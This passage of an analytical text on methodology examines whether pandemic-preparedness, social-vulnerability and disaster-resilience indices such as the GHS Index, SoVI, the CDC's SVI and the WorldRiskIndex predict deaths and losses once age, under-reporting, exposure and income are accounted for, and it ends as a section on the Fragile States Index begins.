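The method requires a fairly complete count of all deaths, which many poor countries lack. For those countries, researchers use a statistical model to estimate excess deaths from other information about the country. The most important disagreements about the preparedness rankings come from these estimates.

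Age, a confounder in the early tests, needs a separate adjustment. The usual method would compare death rates within each age group, but few countries publish them. Indirect standardisation needs only the number of people of each age. It applies a reference country's death rates to every other country's population, and divides the actual deaths by the result:

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ(reference death rate at age i × population at age i)

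A ratio of 1 means a country lost as many people as the reference country would have with the same age structure. Suppose the reference country lost 50 per 100,000 people under 65 and 1,500 per 100,000 people above that age.

| | Norvia | Sundra |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per 100,000 | 150 | 20 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 95% | 10% |
| True deaths per 100,000 | 158 | 200 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
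| Expected deaths per 100,000 at the reference rates | 340 | 108 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 0.46 | 1.85 |

Norvia's reported death rate is 7.5 times Sundra's. After both corrections, Sundra's mortality is four times Norvia's.

### The re-test by the index's partners

*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, *BMJ Global Health*, 2023) applied this method to 183 countries. It used excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), with the United States as the reference country.

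The researchers came mainly from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which helps to run the GHS Index. Three of the eight worked at NTI, and the senior author, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to create the index. The article lists these affiliations but declares no competing interests. The researchers' ties to the index are a reason to check the analysis closely, although the article reports results that weaken its conclusion.

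Before the age adjustment, excess mortality had a non-significant correlation of 0.11 with the index. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality for their age structure. Each extra five points on the index was associated with a comparative mortality ratio 0.29 lower, or 0.21 lower after Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income per person. A difference of 0.21 is moderate relative to the world average ratio of 1.79.

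NTI and its partners described the result more strongly. An NTI vice president said it provided "clear evidence of the immense value" of preparedness, according to *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The GHS Index website says that the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower mortality than less prepared ones. But if the data were roughly normal, a correlation of −0.39 would mean that the better-prepared country had the lower ratio in about 63 per cent of pairs of countries, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The United States ranked first in the index but had a higher ratio than 62 other countries.

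The link also came disproportionately from the risk environment category, which covers matters such as government effectiveness and inequality. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.25 for detection and −0.29 for the health system. Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, so they set a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0009. After adjustment for income, risk environment was the only one of the six categories to meet that threshold. The whole index narrowly missed it, with a p-value of 0.0015. That is still reasonably good evidence for the study's main hypothesis, but the evidence for particular capacities, such as laboratories or emergency plans, is much weaker.

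### Which correction changed the result

The later tests differed from the early ones in their date, the completeness of their death counts and their treatment of age, and each difference seems to have affected the results.

Goldschmidt's correlations between preparedness scores and death rates in 20 European countries isolate the effect of the date. The correlation was positive in July 2020, −0.55 in July 2021 and −0.71 by the end of 2021. These figures use reported deaths and are not adjusted for age, but both problems were smaller from the start because Goldschmidt chose neighbouring countries with similar age structures and fairly reliable data. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia, which had low preparedness scores for the group, were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later. Their early success apparently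 reflected a mild first wave. With 20 countries the estimates are rough, and an approximate 95 per cent interval for the July 2021 figure runs from −0.80 to −0.14.

Ledesma and colleagues' 2024 study shows the effect of the other two corrections. It measures each country's deaths from the date of its first reported case, so a country does not look more successful just because the virus arrived late. The table shows the ratio of death rates associated with a 10 per cent higher GHS score, such as 44 instead of 40, among countries with similar incomes. A ratio of 1.09 means a death rate 9 per cent higher.

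| Deaths used in the test | After 100 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The article's text gives the change at 300 days as 1.03 to 0.90, but its table lists 1.03 as the figure for 100 days. Either way, the ratio falls from above 1 to below 1, and the two corrections contribute about equally. The final ratio at 300 days is borderline significant, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.81 to 1.00.

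A 10 per cent higher score was also associated with about an 11 per cent higher share of deaths being recorded. Dividing the reported ratio of 1.09 by 1.11 gives 0.98, close to the corrected figure of 0.99. The two figures agree by definition, because the share recorded is the official count divided by IHME's estimate. The calculation shows how under-reporting could have produced the early results, but the correction depends on the accuracy of IHME's estimate.

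Different methods also made the apparent harm from preparedness almost disappear, but they didn't show a benefit. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) measured the severity of COVID-19 in 85 countries during the first wave by comparing deaths with recoveries. When each variable was considered separately, GHS scores had the strongest positive correlations with severity. In models that included many variables together, the age of the population was the main predictor, and the remaining link with the detection score was almost negligible. Countries with higher scores also had fewer excess deaths that were not officially attributed to COVID-19, as would be expected if less prepared countries under-reported their COVID-19 deaths.

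### Islands and land borders

Boyd, Baker and Wilson suspected that including islands obscured a relationship between GHS scores and deaths in other countries. Many small island states have low scores, but they could close their borders and keep the virus out. Their few deaths make the index look like a worse predictor when all countries are tested together.

Boyd, Baker and Wilson therefore analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately in a study published in *BMJ Open* in December 2025. They used the 2019 scores and age-standardised excess mortality for 2020 and 2021, and controlled for income and government corruption. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the other jurisdictions averaged 193. Among the islands, excess deaths had no meaningful relationship with the index. Among the other jurisdictions, a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 could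 expect 26.7 fewer if its score were ten points higher.

The controls make this one of the more demanding re-tests. Corruption is closely related to the quality of government, which the index partly measures, so adjusting for corruption also removes some of what the index measures. The model explained 48 per cent of the variation in mortality outside the islands, but that figure reflects income and corruption as well as the index.

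An earlier version of the analysis used the 2021 scores and reported simple correlations with mortality. Outside the islands, Pearson's r was −0.53 and Spearman's rho was −0.61. Among the islands, r was −0.17 and rho was zero. That version also found that, outside the islands, each extra five points was associated with about half a percentage point more growth in income per person in both 2020 and 2021. The published study does not support a strong claim about growth because its economic models fitted the data poorly, and Boyd, Baker and Wilson conclude that other factors drove economic performance.

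The finding on islands reveals a gap in the index, which does not treat border control as a capacity. Countries score higher on its trade and travel indicator if they have not restricted either because of infectious disease, or have done so only with regard for international rules. In the 2023 study, this indicator had almost no correlation with mortality. New Zealand would presumably have ranked higher if the index had counted border control as a capacity.

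### Whether the link survives an adjustment for income

Income is the hardest baseline for the index to beat. Among Goldschmidt's 20 countries, excess mortality correlated at −0.69 with the index and slightly more strongly, at −0.71, with income per person. Goldschmidt did not calculate a partial correlation controlling for income. If the index and income correlated at 0.7 in this group, that partial correlation would be about −0.38, which is not significant with so few countries.

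The result can also depend on how researchers adjust for income. An extra $5,000 a year per person matters far more to a poor country's health system than to Switzerland's, so economists often use the logarithm of income, which treats each doubling as an equal step. GHS scores correlate at about 0.45 with income per person, but at about 0.69 with its logarithm. For income to account for the whole correlation of −0.39 in the 2023 study, plain income would have to correlate with mortality at −0.39 / 0.45 = −0.87, which is implausibly strong. The logarithm would need a correlation of only −0.57. Researchers who adjust for plain income could therefore attribute part of wealth's effect to the index.

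In *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures must properly account for national income*, published in the same journal, Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024) objected to how such tests treat income. Two of the paper's four authors, Bollyky and Hulland, had led the *Lancet* study that found no benefit from preparedness. Ledesma and colleagues replied there a month later. Their 2024 study of missing data does use the logarithm of income, and the link between preparedness and lower mortality remains, though only barely at 300 days. When they divided countries into four income groups, the death-rate ratio was below 1 in every group, from 0.78 to 0.91, but none of the four results was significant on its own.

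A newer study with a different kind of data is less favourable. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) included only the 59 countries with a GHS score and complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, so it did not need a model to fill in missing deaths. The study projected each country's deaths from its 2015–2019 trend and divided the excess by the projected number. This partly adjusts for age, because older populations have more expected deaths.

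Across all 59 countries, higher index scores were associated with significantly lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weak from 2022 onwards. When Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and in most years was not significant in either group. They conclude that the index mainly reflects general differences between richer and poorer countries, and is less useful for predicting deaths among countries at a similar stage of development.

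Part of the loss of significance must come from splitting a small sample. The narrower range of scores within each group matters less. The advanced economies averaged 58 points and the emerging ones 47, with a spread of about nine points inside each group. If the groups were of equal size, the narrower range would lower a correlation of 0.50 only to about 0.45. The sample also overrepresented richer countries, so it provides little evidence about places like Sundra, where the index might matter most.

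### How much depends on one set of estimates

The re-tests that found a benefit after adjusting for income are weakened by their shared reliance on IHME's work. Both studies by Ledesma and colleagues used IHME's estimates, and Boyd, Baker and Wilson used the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME coordinates. In their 2023 analysis, Ledesma and colleagues found that the mortality ratio was 0.21 lower for each five-point increase in score. When they repeated the analysis with excess deaths from the WHO and from *The Economist*, the link disappeared. The ratio was 0.07 higher with the WHO's figures and 0.01 higher with *The Economist*'s, and neither result differed significantly from zero. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

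The three sources' estimates differ most for countries with the worst records. For countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on reported deaths, because their results correlate with those reports and IHME's do not. The Zambian study gives some support to higher estimates. But Markovic and colleagues found that official COVID-19 counts were by far the best predictor of excess deaths in their sample, so the complete lack of correlation between IHME's estimates and reported deaths does not clearly count in IHME's favour.

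Another possible problem is that IHME estimated excess deaths for almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia from other characteristics of those countries. If these include anything close to what the GHS Index measures, such as the quality of health care, part of the correlation could come from the model itself. Better death registration in these regions would settle the matter more convincingly than another regression on the same estimates. Using IHME's figures does not guarantee a correlation, however, since Bollyky and colleagues also relied on modelled infections and deaths and found no link.

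### Corrections chosen after the event

All of these researchers knew the results of the early tests when they designed their own. They could use any of three sets of excess-death estimates and either of two editions of the index, include or exclude islands, and use income or its logarithm. Those choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible tests, and the choice of end date adds more.

The two corrections to the death counts are less suspect than the separation of islands. Epidemiologists routinely adjust for age, and the designers of a rival index had warned in 2019 about under-reporting. A careful tester could have planned both corrections before the pandemic, so the old results on raw deaths deserve little weight as evidence against the index. Separating islands has a convincing physical reason, but researchers proposed it after islands had done well. It also depends on how islands are defined.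 Boyd, Baker and Wilson count the United Kingdom, ranked second in 2019, as an island. This removes it from the non-island group, where the index succeeds, although one country in more than 140 is unlikely to change the result much.

The edition of the index also matters. The 2023 study mainly used the 2021 edition, although the deaths began in 2020. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly the same result with the 2019 edition, and Boyd, Baker and Wilson used 2019 scores from the start. Using 2019 scores largely removes the worry about leakage if they are the scores published in October 2019, but less so if NTI recalculated them later with its revised questions.

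A stricter test would choose the source of death data, the adjustments and the treatment of islands now, then apply them to the next pandemic. Until then, the corrected results justify dropping the claim that preparedness made countries do worse. They provide moderate evidence that high-scoring countries did better, but only weak evidence that the index adds much to a forecast based on income. However, *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, still states that studies have found no association between preparedness measures and outcomes.

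### Is prediction the wrong test?

Some defenders of the rankings think neither set of results should be used to judge them. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, accept that predictive validity is a common standard. For example, hospitals that score higher on a measure of how well they follow infection-control rules should have fewer deaths after surgery. But they argue that preparedness measures are different.

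Their main reason is that capacity saves lives only if somebody uses it, which takes political leadership, public trust and an ability to adapt quickly. The measures do not capture these well. *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?*, a post that restates the argument, adds that comparing countries at one point in time is a poor way to judge the effect of an intervention. The measures exist to identify gaps that governments should fill. Countries would struggle to hold one another to a promise of good leadership, as they can with a promise to build laboratories. On this view, the capacities are necessary but not sufficient for a good response.

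The index's creators take a similar position. In the 2023 study, Ledesma and colleagues write that the index was never meant as "a predictive model" of how countries would respond, and call it an inventory of resources and plans. Yet in the same article they test the index as a predictor and conclude that preparing for pandemics effectively reduces deaths. This is consistent, since an inventory built for another purpose can also predict outcomes. But anyone who counts a favourable test as support for the index must also count an unfavourable one against it.

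Critics can reply that a measure of capacity with no link to outcomes cannot guide spending. Suppose a donor can pay either for laboratories that would raise Sundra's score by ten points or for sick pay that would leave it unchanged. The score is a reason to choose the laboratories only if higher scores lead to fewer deaths, or to something else the donor values. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded that these measures needed a fundamental reassessment because they had failed to predict outcomes.

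If the defence is right that the capacities were necessary, nearly all countries without them should have done badly. But many of the islands had low scores and few deaths. The capacities might still be necessary for countries that cannot keep a virus out.

If poor use of capacity hid its benefits, the link between capacity and lower mortality should become stronger once researchers account for how governments responded. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for an index of how strict each government's restrictions were. The reduction in the mortality ratio for each five-point increase in preparedness score grew from 0.21 to 0.27. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer would expect a change in this direction, but it is small, and the strictness of restrictions is a crude measure of leadership.

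A measure of capacity should also predict how well countries perform the task that the capacity is for, even if deaths depend on much else. The 2024 study makes it possible to test this for detection, because countries that are good at detection should find more of their infections. After adjustment for income, countries with moderate to high laboratory capacity recorded about twice the share of infections that countries without it did. But the indicator for real-time surveillance and reporting was not associated with the share of infections or deaths recorded. The overall GHS score was also not associated with testing rates, the study's only measure of detection that did not rely on a model. Outside detection, Boyd, Baker and Wilson cite research in which countries with higher scores were better protected against falls in childhood immunisation between 2020 and 2022.

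These results support parts of the index better than its total score. A health minister can use the index to discover that the country lacks a laboratory network, which is worth knowing whether or not the ranking predicts deaths. The total score is less useful for deciding what to do next, because its strongest link with mortality comes from the quality of government and social conditions, which a grant for emergency planning will not change. The studies also disagree about detection. Jang and colleagues found that it was one of only two categories that mattered in 2021, but it had one of the weakest links with mortality in the 2023 study.

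Even a reliable correlation between scores and deaths would not show that raising a score saves lives. To show that, researchers would need to follow countries that improved particular capacities before an epidemic and compare them with similar countries that did not.

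## Disaster indices and the task of separating vulnerability from exposure

Nearly every country faced the same virus in 2020, but a flood can ruin one county and miss the next. Disaster researchers therefore divide risk into three parts. The hazard is the physical event, such as a storm surge of a certain height. Exposure is the people and property in its path. Vulnerability is how much harm they suffer once it reaches them, which may depend on age, poverty, housing and whether a household owns a car. Definitions vary, but a common shorthand multiplies the three:

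risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

An index of social vulnerability covers only vulnerability, not exposure. If a researcher compares it with raw losses, the result depends heavily on where the storm happened to go.

### Two counties and one flood

Suppose an index gives Seaview, a wealthy coastal county, a vulnerability score of 20 out of 100, and Millbrook, a poor county further inland, a score of 80. A storm floods parts of both, and a researcher counts the households that still cannot live at home a month later.

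| | Seaview | Millbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability score | 20 | 80 |
| Households | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flooded households | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Average depth of water | 2 metres | 0.5 metres |
| Displaced households | 1,500 | 500 |
| Displaced, as a share of all households | 15% | 5% |
| Displaced, as a share of flooded households | 25% | 50% |

The index ranked Millbrook County as more vulnerable than Seaview County, and a flooded household in Millbrook was twice as likely to be displaced. This comparison understates the difference in vulnerability, because the water in Millbrook was only a quarter as deep. The ranking seems wrong when the counties are compared by the number of homes lost, because Seaview lost three times as many.

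If such a flood has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected number of displaced households is 0.01 × 6,000 × 0.25 = 15 a year in Seaview and 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.50 = 5 in Millbrook. Seaview is therefore at greater risk, although Millbrook is more vulnerable. An engineer deciding where to build a sea wall needs the ranking by risk, but ranking by vulnerability is what an official needs when deciding which flooded households to visit first.

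With hundreds of places, researchers usually allow for the hazard with a regression such as

ln(outcome) = a + b × vulnerability score + c × water depth + error

The index passes if b is positive and unlikely to be that large by chance. This test works only if the control captures how hard the flood hit each place. If it doesn't, b will partly reflect exposure, and an index that rates wealthy coastal towns as safe will look wrong. The control can also remove some of the effect of vulnerability itself. Poor families may live on a flood plain because land there is cheap, in which case poverty harms them partly by exposing them to floods.

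### Four models and Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in October 2012. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, compared four models of vulnerability with what happened in census tracts, small areas that the US Census Bureau uses for its statistics. Their outcomes came from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA):

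- residents who applied for federal aid, as a share of the population
- homes with flood damage, as a share of all homes
- losses to buildings, relative to the median house value
- renters with damaged belongings, as a share of renter households

The University of South Carolina's Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) reduces 27 census variables to eight statistical factors and adds them up. The CDC's Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) adds up 15 variables. The third model uses 26 variables with weights from a survey of experts. The fourth sorts tracts into five groups, or profiles, with similar populations and doesn't produce a score.

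Rufat and colleagues used only tracts that touched the flooded area and had some recorded damage or applications, leaving 608 to 1,084 tracts for each outcome. They controlled for the maximum water depth in each tract. They also used spatial regressions to account for similar results in neighbouring tracts. The table shows whether more vulnerable tracts had worse outcomes, counting only results significant at the 1 per cent level.

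| Model | Aid applicants | Damaged homes | Property loss | Affected renters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoVI | Worse, as expected | Worse, as expected | No clear link | No clear link |
| Expert weights | Worse, as expected | Worse, as expected | No clear link | Worse, as expected |
| CDC's SVI | No clear link | Better | Better | Better |
| Profiles | Worse, as expected | Worse, as expected | Worse, as expected | Worse, as expected |

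None of the three indices explained property loss in the expected direction, and the SVI explained none of the outcomes in that direction. The study involved more than 100 tests, and with a Bonferroni correction only two of the indices' results remain significant: the expert-weighted index's link with affected renters, and the SVI's link with the same outcome in the wrong direction.

The profiles did best, and Rufat and colleagues recommend them. Most of that success comes from one profile, which covers tracts with many elderly people, nursing-home residents, vacant homes and mobile homes. At the same water depth, these tracts had about 1.6 times the share of damaged homes and 2.3 times the relative property loss of the middle group. The other high-vulnerability profile covers places with many poor households, renters and single mothers, including much of the Bronx and Newark. It was significantly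 linked only to property loss, and that link would not remain significant after the correction. Elderly residents and vacant homes are also common in seaside towns, so the first profile's results may partly reflect exposure.

The control for flooding was probably too weak to rule this out. Maximum depth measures the water at the deepest point in a tract, not how many homes flooded. Rufat and colleagues also divided the outcomes by all the people or homes in a tract, the same calculation that made Seaview look worse than Millbrook. In the regressions with the three indices, depth was not significantly related to the share of residents who applied for aid. Flooding is unlikely to have had so little effect on requests for flood aid, so depth must be a poor measure of how hard the storm hit each tract.

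The SVI treats homes in large buildings and households without cars as signs of vulnerability, which raises the scores of tracts in Manhattan. Rufat and colleagues point out that in Manhattan these are features of an expensive district with good public transport. A tenth-floor flat may also stay dry when the street below floods, which could help explain why renters in tracts with high SVI scores reported less damage.

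Even where the indices predicted an outcome, they explained little of its variation. In ordinary regressions, an index and water depth together explained between 0.3 and 14 per cent, and the 14 per cent came from the SVI's association with renters, which ran in the direction opposite to the one expected. The spatial regressions fitted much better, with values of up to 0.69 on a similar measure, but mostly because neighbouring tracts resemble each other.

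The scores tested also did not fully predate the storm. Rufat and colleagues built all four models from 2008 to 2012 census surveys, the last two months of which came after Sandy. Few residents' ages or incomes will have changed in that time, so this is a smaller problem than the measurement of flooding.

### The CDC's objections and the reply

Five CDC researchers, including Hallisey and Barry Flanagan, who led the design of the SVI, objected in a published comment, *On the Validity of Validation*. They doubt that applications for aid measure harm well, because the most vulnerable people may be least able to deal with the paperwork. This objection applies to all four outcomes, since FEMA inspected homes and recorded damage only after a household had applied. The study also left out flooded tracts where nobody applied.

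However, the bias could go in either direction. The aid programme was for urgent needs that insurance did not cover, and it served people who could not afford a disaster loan, so poorer households had more reason to apply. The objection also does not easily explain why the expert-weighted index did better than the SVI with the same FEMA data.

Flanagan and colleagues also found errors in the data. The file they received from Rufat listed 1,205 tracts and recorded a water depth of zero for 201 flooded tracts in New York. They add that expensive homes tend to be on the oceanfront, so they were not surprised that places with low SVI scores suffered more damage. An accurate control for flooding should have removed this effect, as in the case of Seaview and Millbrook, but the depth errors made the control inaccurate. The SVI's wrong signs are therefore weaker evidence against it than they first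 appear.

Other parts of the comment are less convincing. Flanagan and colleagues defend the SVI's treatment of Manhattan by pointing out that people in tall buildings had few ways out during the attacks of 11 September 2001. That may be true of an attack on a skyscraper, but it suggests that one score cannot describe vulnerability to every hazard. They also describe the SVI as a tool for local officials to combine with their own knowledge, which makes it harder for a test of the score alone to count against the index.

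The CDC researchers accept that the SVI did not identify the most vulnerable people in this study, but warn readers not to generalise from one storm. In their reply, *Answer to the CDC*, Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2021) present this as agreement with their findings and conclusions. They quote the CDC researchers but leave out the words "In this aspect", which limited the agreement. The larger disagreement is reflected in the reply's subtitle, *Validation Must Precede Promotion*. The CDC was already recommending the SVI to health officials while still testing it.

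The CDC later published a review of those tests. Freelander, Scroggins and Flanagan (2024), in *A Validity Assessment of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, conclude that the SVI performs well overall, but not as a predictor of deaths in sudden, extreme disasters. It was not significantly associated with deaths from Sandy. In the tornado outbreak of April 2011, tornadoes were not clearly deadlier in places with high scores, although the study had too few data for a precise estimate.

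The Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) did better with heat. Across counties in Georgia, each 10 per cent increase in SVI ranking was associated with a 31 per cent higher death rate from heat and an 18 per cent higher rate of emergency visits. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, areas that scored as vulnerable on income, jobs and education recovered more slowly than less vulnerable areas nearby, even though the less vulnerable areas had deeper flooding.

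Freelander and colleagues suggest that an extreme event can overwhelm rich and poor alike. Another possible explanation is uneven exposure. A heatwave covers a whole state fairly evenly, but a tornado can destroy one street and leave the next untouched, which may hide any effect of vulnerability. The review mentions only two studies in which the SVI performed poorly, both about deaths, and omits the unfavourable test by Rufat and colleagues.

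### Five indices in the south-eastern United States

The results of a test that covers many disasters depend less on the path of any one storm. *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) used records of disasters in ten southern states between 2000 and 2012. These records covered more than 67,000 cases of a disaster in a county, with over $170 billion in property losses and 3,394 deaths.

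They tested SoVI, the SVI and three indices of resilience, a community's ability to withstand and recover from a disaster. The Baseline Resilience Index for Communities (BRIC) has 36 indicators, the Community Disaster Resilience Index (CDRI) has 75 and the Resilience Capacity Index (RCI) has 12. Higher scores should go with more harm for the vulnerability indices and less harm for the resilience indices.

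For property losses, Bakkensen and colleagues controlled for the strength of each event, the value of property in the county and how often disasters struck there. They advise against comparing the sizes of the coefficients because each index has its own scale, so the table converts the coefficients for losses into the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each index. The comparison is still rough because the indices cover different counties.

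| Index | Losses, for a score one standard deviation higher | Deaths | Disaster declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDRI (resilience) | 15% lower | Fewer | No clear link |
| RCI (resilience) | 6% lower | Fewer | No clear link |
| BRIC (resilience) | 9% higher (wrong sign) | No clear link | More (wrong sign) |
| SoVI (vulnerability) | 17% higher | No clear link | More |
| SVI (vulnerability) | 10% higher | More, but only at the 10% level | Fewer (wrong sign), but only at the 10% level |

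Four of the five indices had the expected relationship with losses. At the usual 5 per cent level, only the CDRI and the RCI explained deaths, and only SoVI explained declarations. Bakkensen and colleagues write in their abstract that two indices explained declarations as expected, but their results support this only for SoVI. They consider declarations the least reliable of the three outcomes because politics influences them.

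Two tests of SoVI suggest how much controls can affect its relationship with disaster declarations. SoVI's creators compared its 1990 scores with the frequency of declarations and found a weak tendency for counties with higher scores to have fewer declarations. Bakkensen and colleagues controlled for population density and the frequency of disasters, and found that counties with higher scores tended to have more declarations. The two tests also used different periods and counties, so the controls may not fully explain the difference.

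BRIC's failure is harder to explain. It had the wrong sign whether or not Bakkensen and colleagues controlled for the value of property. That makes the result hard to attribute to BRIC's tendency to rate urban and coastal counties as resilient, even though a storm has more to destroy in a city. BRIC also correlates at 0.81 with the CDRI, which had the right sign, so two indices that agree closely can still give opposite results when tested against losses. But the CDRI covers only 143 counties near the Gulf of Mexico, while BRIC covers 736 across eight states, so geography may explain some of the difference.

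The study again controlled only partly for the hazard. It had data on event strength only for some types of disaster, such as flash floods, hail, thunderstorms and tornadoes, so its main test of losses provides little evidence about hurricanes. The main test of deaths did not control for strength at all, because doing so would have excluded too many events. It also included only events that killed at least one person, so it could not show whether vulnerable counties were more likely to have any deaths.

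The RCI also used data from 2009 and 2010, after most of the disasters in the study. A storm in 2005 could have lowered a city's income or employment, and therefore its later resilience score. The RCI would then seem to predict damage that had partly caused the score. This is probably a smaller problem for SoVI, the SVI and BRIC, which rely mainly on slower-changing census data.

Higher SVI scores were associated with higher losses in this study but with lower losses after Sandy. Both results may be right. In the area Sandy flooded, expensive homes were often closest to the water, whereas the southern data include many poor rural counties and many kinds of disaster. The studies also measured losses differently, one in dollars per event and the other relative to local house prices.

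Some indices include hazard in the score. *Understanding Resilience in Communities Across the U.S. Coastline* (Freitag, Burkart and Paudyal, 2024) compares a later version of BRIC with the Cumulative Resilience Screening Index, which also includes risk and governance, across American coastal counties. The parts of the two indices that rely on similar social data gave similar results, but the total scores diverged. An index that includes risk is difficult to test because controlling for the hazard also removes part of the index.

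### Recovery as an outcome

Damage and deaths measure a disaster's immediate harm, but resilience also concerns what happens afterwards. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore built an outcome measure from several years of data on each community. In the first of two studies, *Selecting longitudinal community outcomes for resilience indicator validation*, Gu, Dillard and colleagues followed 995 counties from two years before a disaster to five years after it. Each county had only one presidential disaster declaration in those seven years.

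Gu and colleagues chose population, employment, evictions and life expectancy from 14 possible outcomes. They classified each county by whether it resisted the initial impact, declined and recovered, or failed to recover. Suppose two counties each have 10,000 jobs before a flood. One falls to 9,000 and is back at 10,000 five years later, while the other falls only to 9,500 but stays there. The second county resisted the flood better but did not recover. An index that predicts only the initial damage would rank it higher, although it ends up with fewer jobs.

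The second study, *Assessment of community resilience frameworks* by Gu, Dillard and Gerst, tested several common indices of resilience and vulnerability against population, employment and life expectancy. It covered 1,716 counties that had at least one disaster declaration over two decades. The analysis used structural equation modelling, which estimates the links between disruption, index scores and outcomes simultaneously and treats resilience as an unobserved trait that underlies the outcomes.

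More complex indices did not necessarily represent resilience better, and those that first combine indicators into themes and then combine the themes had some unexpected links with the outcomes. These findings count against the common assumption that adding indicators and layers improves an index. They are consistent with the results from the south-eastern states, where the RCI, with 12 indicators, did better than BRIC, with 36.

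The outcomes the NIST researchers chose are closer to the meaning of resilience than insurance claims or aid applications are, but a disaster's effect on them is harder to separate from other changes. A county can lose jobs because a factory closes, and life expectancy can fall because of drug overdoses. The researchers also chose the outcomes partly because they expected them to be related to a county's characteristics before the disaster. This could favour indices that include those characteristics, since a poor county may have fared worse even without a disaster.

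### Deaths per event around the world

The WorldRiskIndex measures exposure separately from vulnerability. Jörn Birkmann and Torsten Welle developed it for a German alliance of aid organisations, according to the University of Stuttgart's *WorldRiskIndex* page. The 2017 edition, published by Welthungerhilfe (2017), covered 171 countries and combined exposure to hazards such as earthquakes and floods with three sets of social conditions: vulnerability (including nutrition and economic circumstances), capacity to cope (including health care and early warnings), and capacity to adapt. A country can therefore rank high because it is highly exposed to hazards, because its people are poorly protected, or both.

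Birkmann later led a study of the vulnerability measures in this index and in INFORM, another global risk index. The study, *Understanding human vulnerability to climate change* (Birkmann, Jamshed and colleagues, 2022), found that floods, droughts and storms killed 15 times as many people per event in countries ranked high in vulnerability as in those ranked low. It concluded that the most vulnerable countries deserve priority, as well as those that face the worst climate hazards.

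Dividing deaths by the number of events accounts for some countries having many more floods than others, but events also differ in size. If a typical event in a highly vulnerable country reached three times as many people as one in a less vulnerable country, the 15-fold gap in deaths per event would shrink to a five-fold gap in the death rate among those exposed. *Global-scale river flood vulnerability in the last 50 years* adjusts for this by dividing reported deaths by the modelled number of people in the flooded area, the same step that reversed the order of Seaview and Millbrook.

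That study used EM-DAT, a global disaster database that is meant to include any flood that kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a declared emergency or a call for international help. Many such floods are missing from it. If poor countries report their deadly floods but miss many milder ones, their average deaths per recorded event will be too high. Missing deaths would have the opposite effect, as they did in the early tests of pandemic preparedness.

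National income probably accounts for much of the gap. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* compares countries by income alone. From 2007 to 2016, the death rate from several hazards combined was 4.4 times as high in low- and lower-middle-income countries as in richer ones. The gap between these two groups had narrowed by a factor of almost 2.5 over four decades, so a comparison that includes older disasters will tend to show a larger gap.

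The ratios of 15 for vulnerability scores and 4.4 for income are not directly comparable, so they don't show that vulnerability scores predict deaths more than three times as well as income. The first compares deaths per event in countries at opposite ends of the vulnerability scale, while the second compares deaths relative to the people exposed in two broad income groups. Comparing only the richest and poorest countries would probably give a ratio well above 4.4. The vulnerability scores also include economic conditions, so they would separate rich countries from poor ones even if their other indicators added nothing. A more demanding test would compare countries with similar incomes but different vulnerability scores, using deaths per person exposed in disasters that occurred after the scores were published.

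## State fragility rankings and the prediction of rare events

The Fragile States Index ranks countries by how vulnerable they are to conflict or collapse. The Fund for Peace, a non-profit in Washington, publishes it and originally called it the Failed States Index. Like the disaster indices, it is meant to measure how badly a country would cope under pressure. But new conflicts are much rarer than floods, so even a good ranking will produce many false alarms.

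The index has twelve indicators, which the Fund for Peace sorts into five groups:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Cohesion | Security apparatus, factionalised elites, group grievance |
| Economic | Economic decline, uneven development, emigration of skilled people |
| Political | State legitimacy, public services, human rights and the rule of law |
| Social | Demographic pressures, refugees and displaced people |
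| Cross-cutting | External intervention |

*Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (Turner, Haken and colleagues, 2024) ranks 179 countries, from Somalia with 111.3 points to Norway with 12.7. Each country's total is the sum of its indicator scores, which run from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst.

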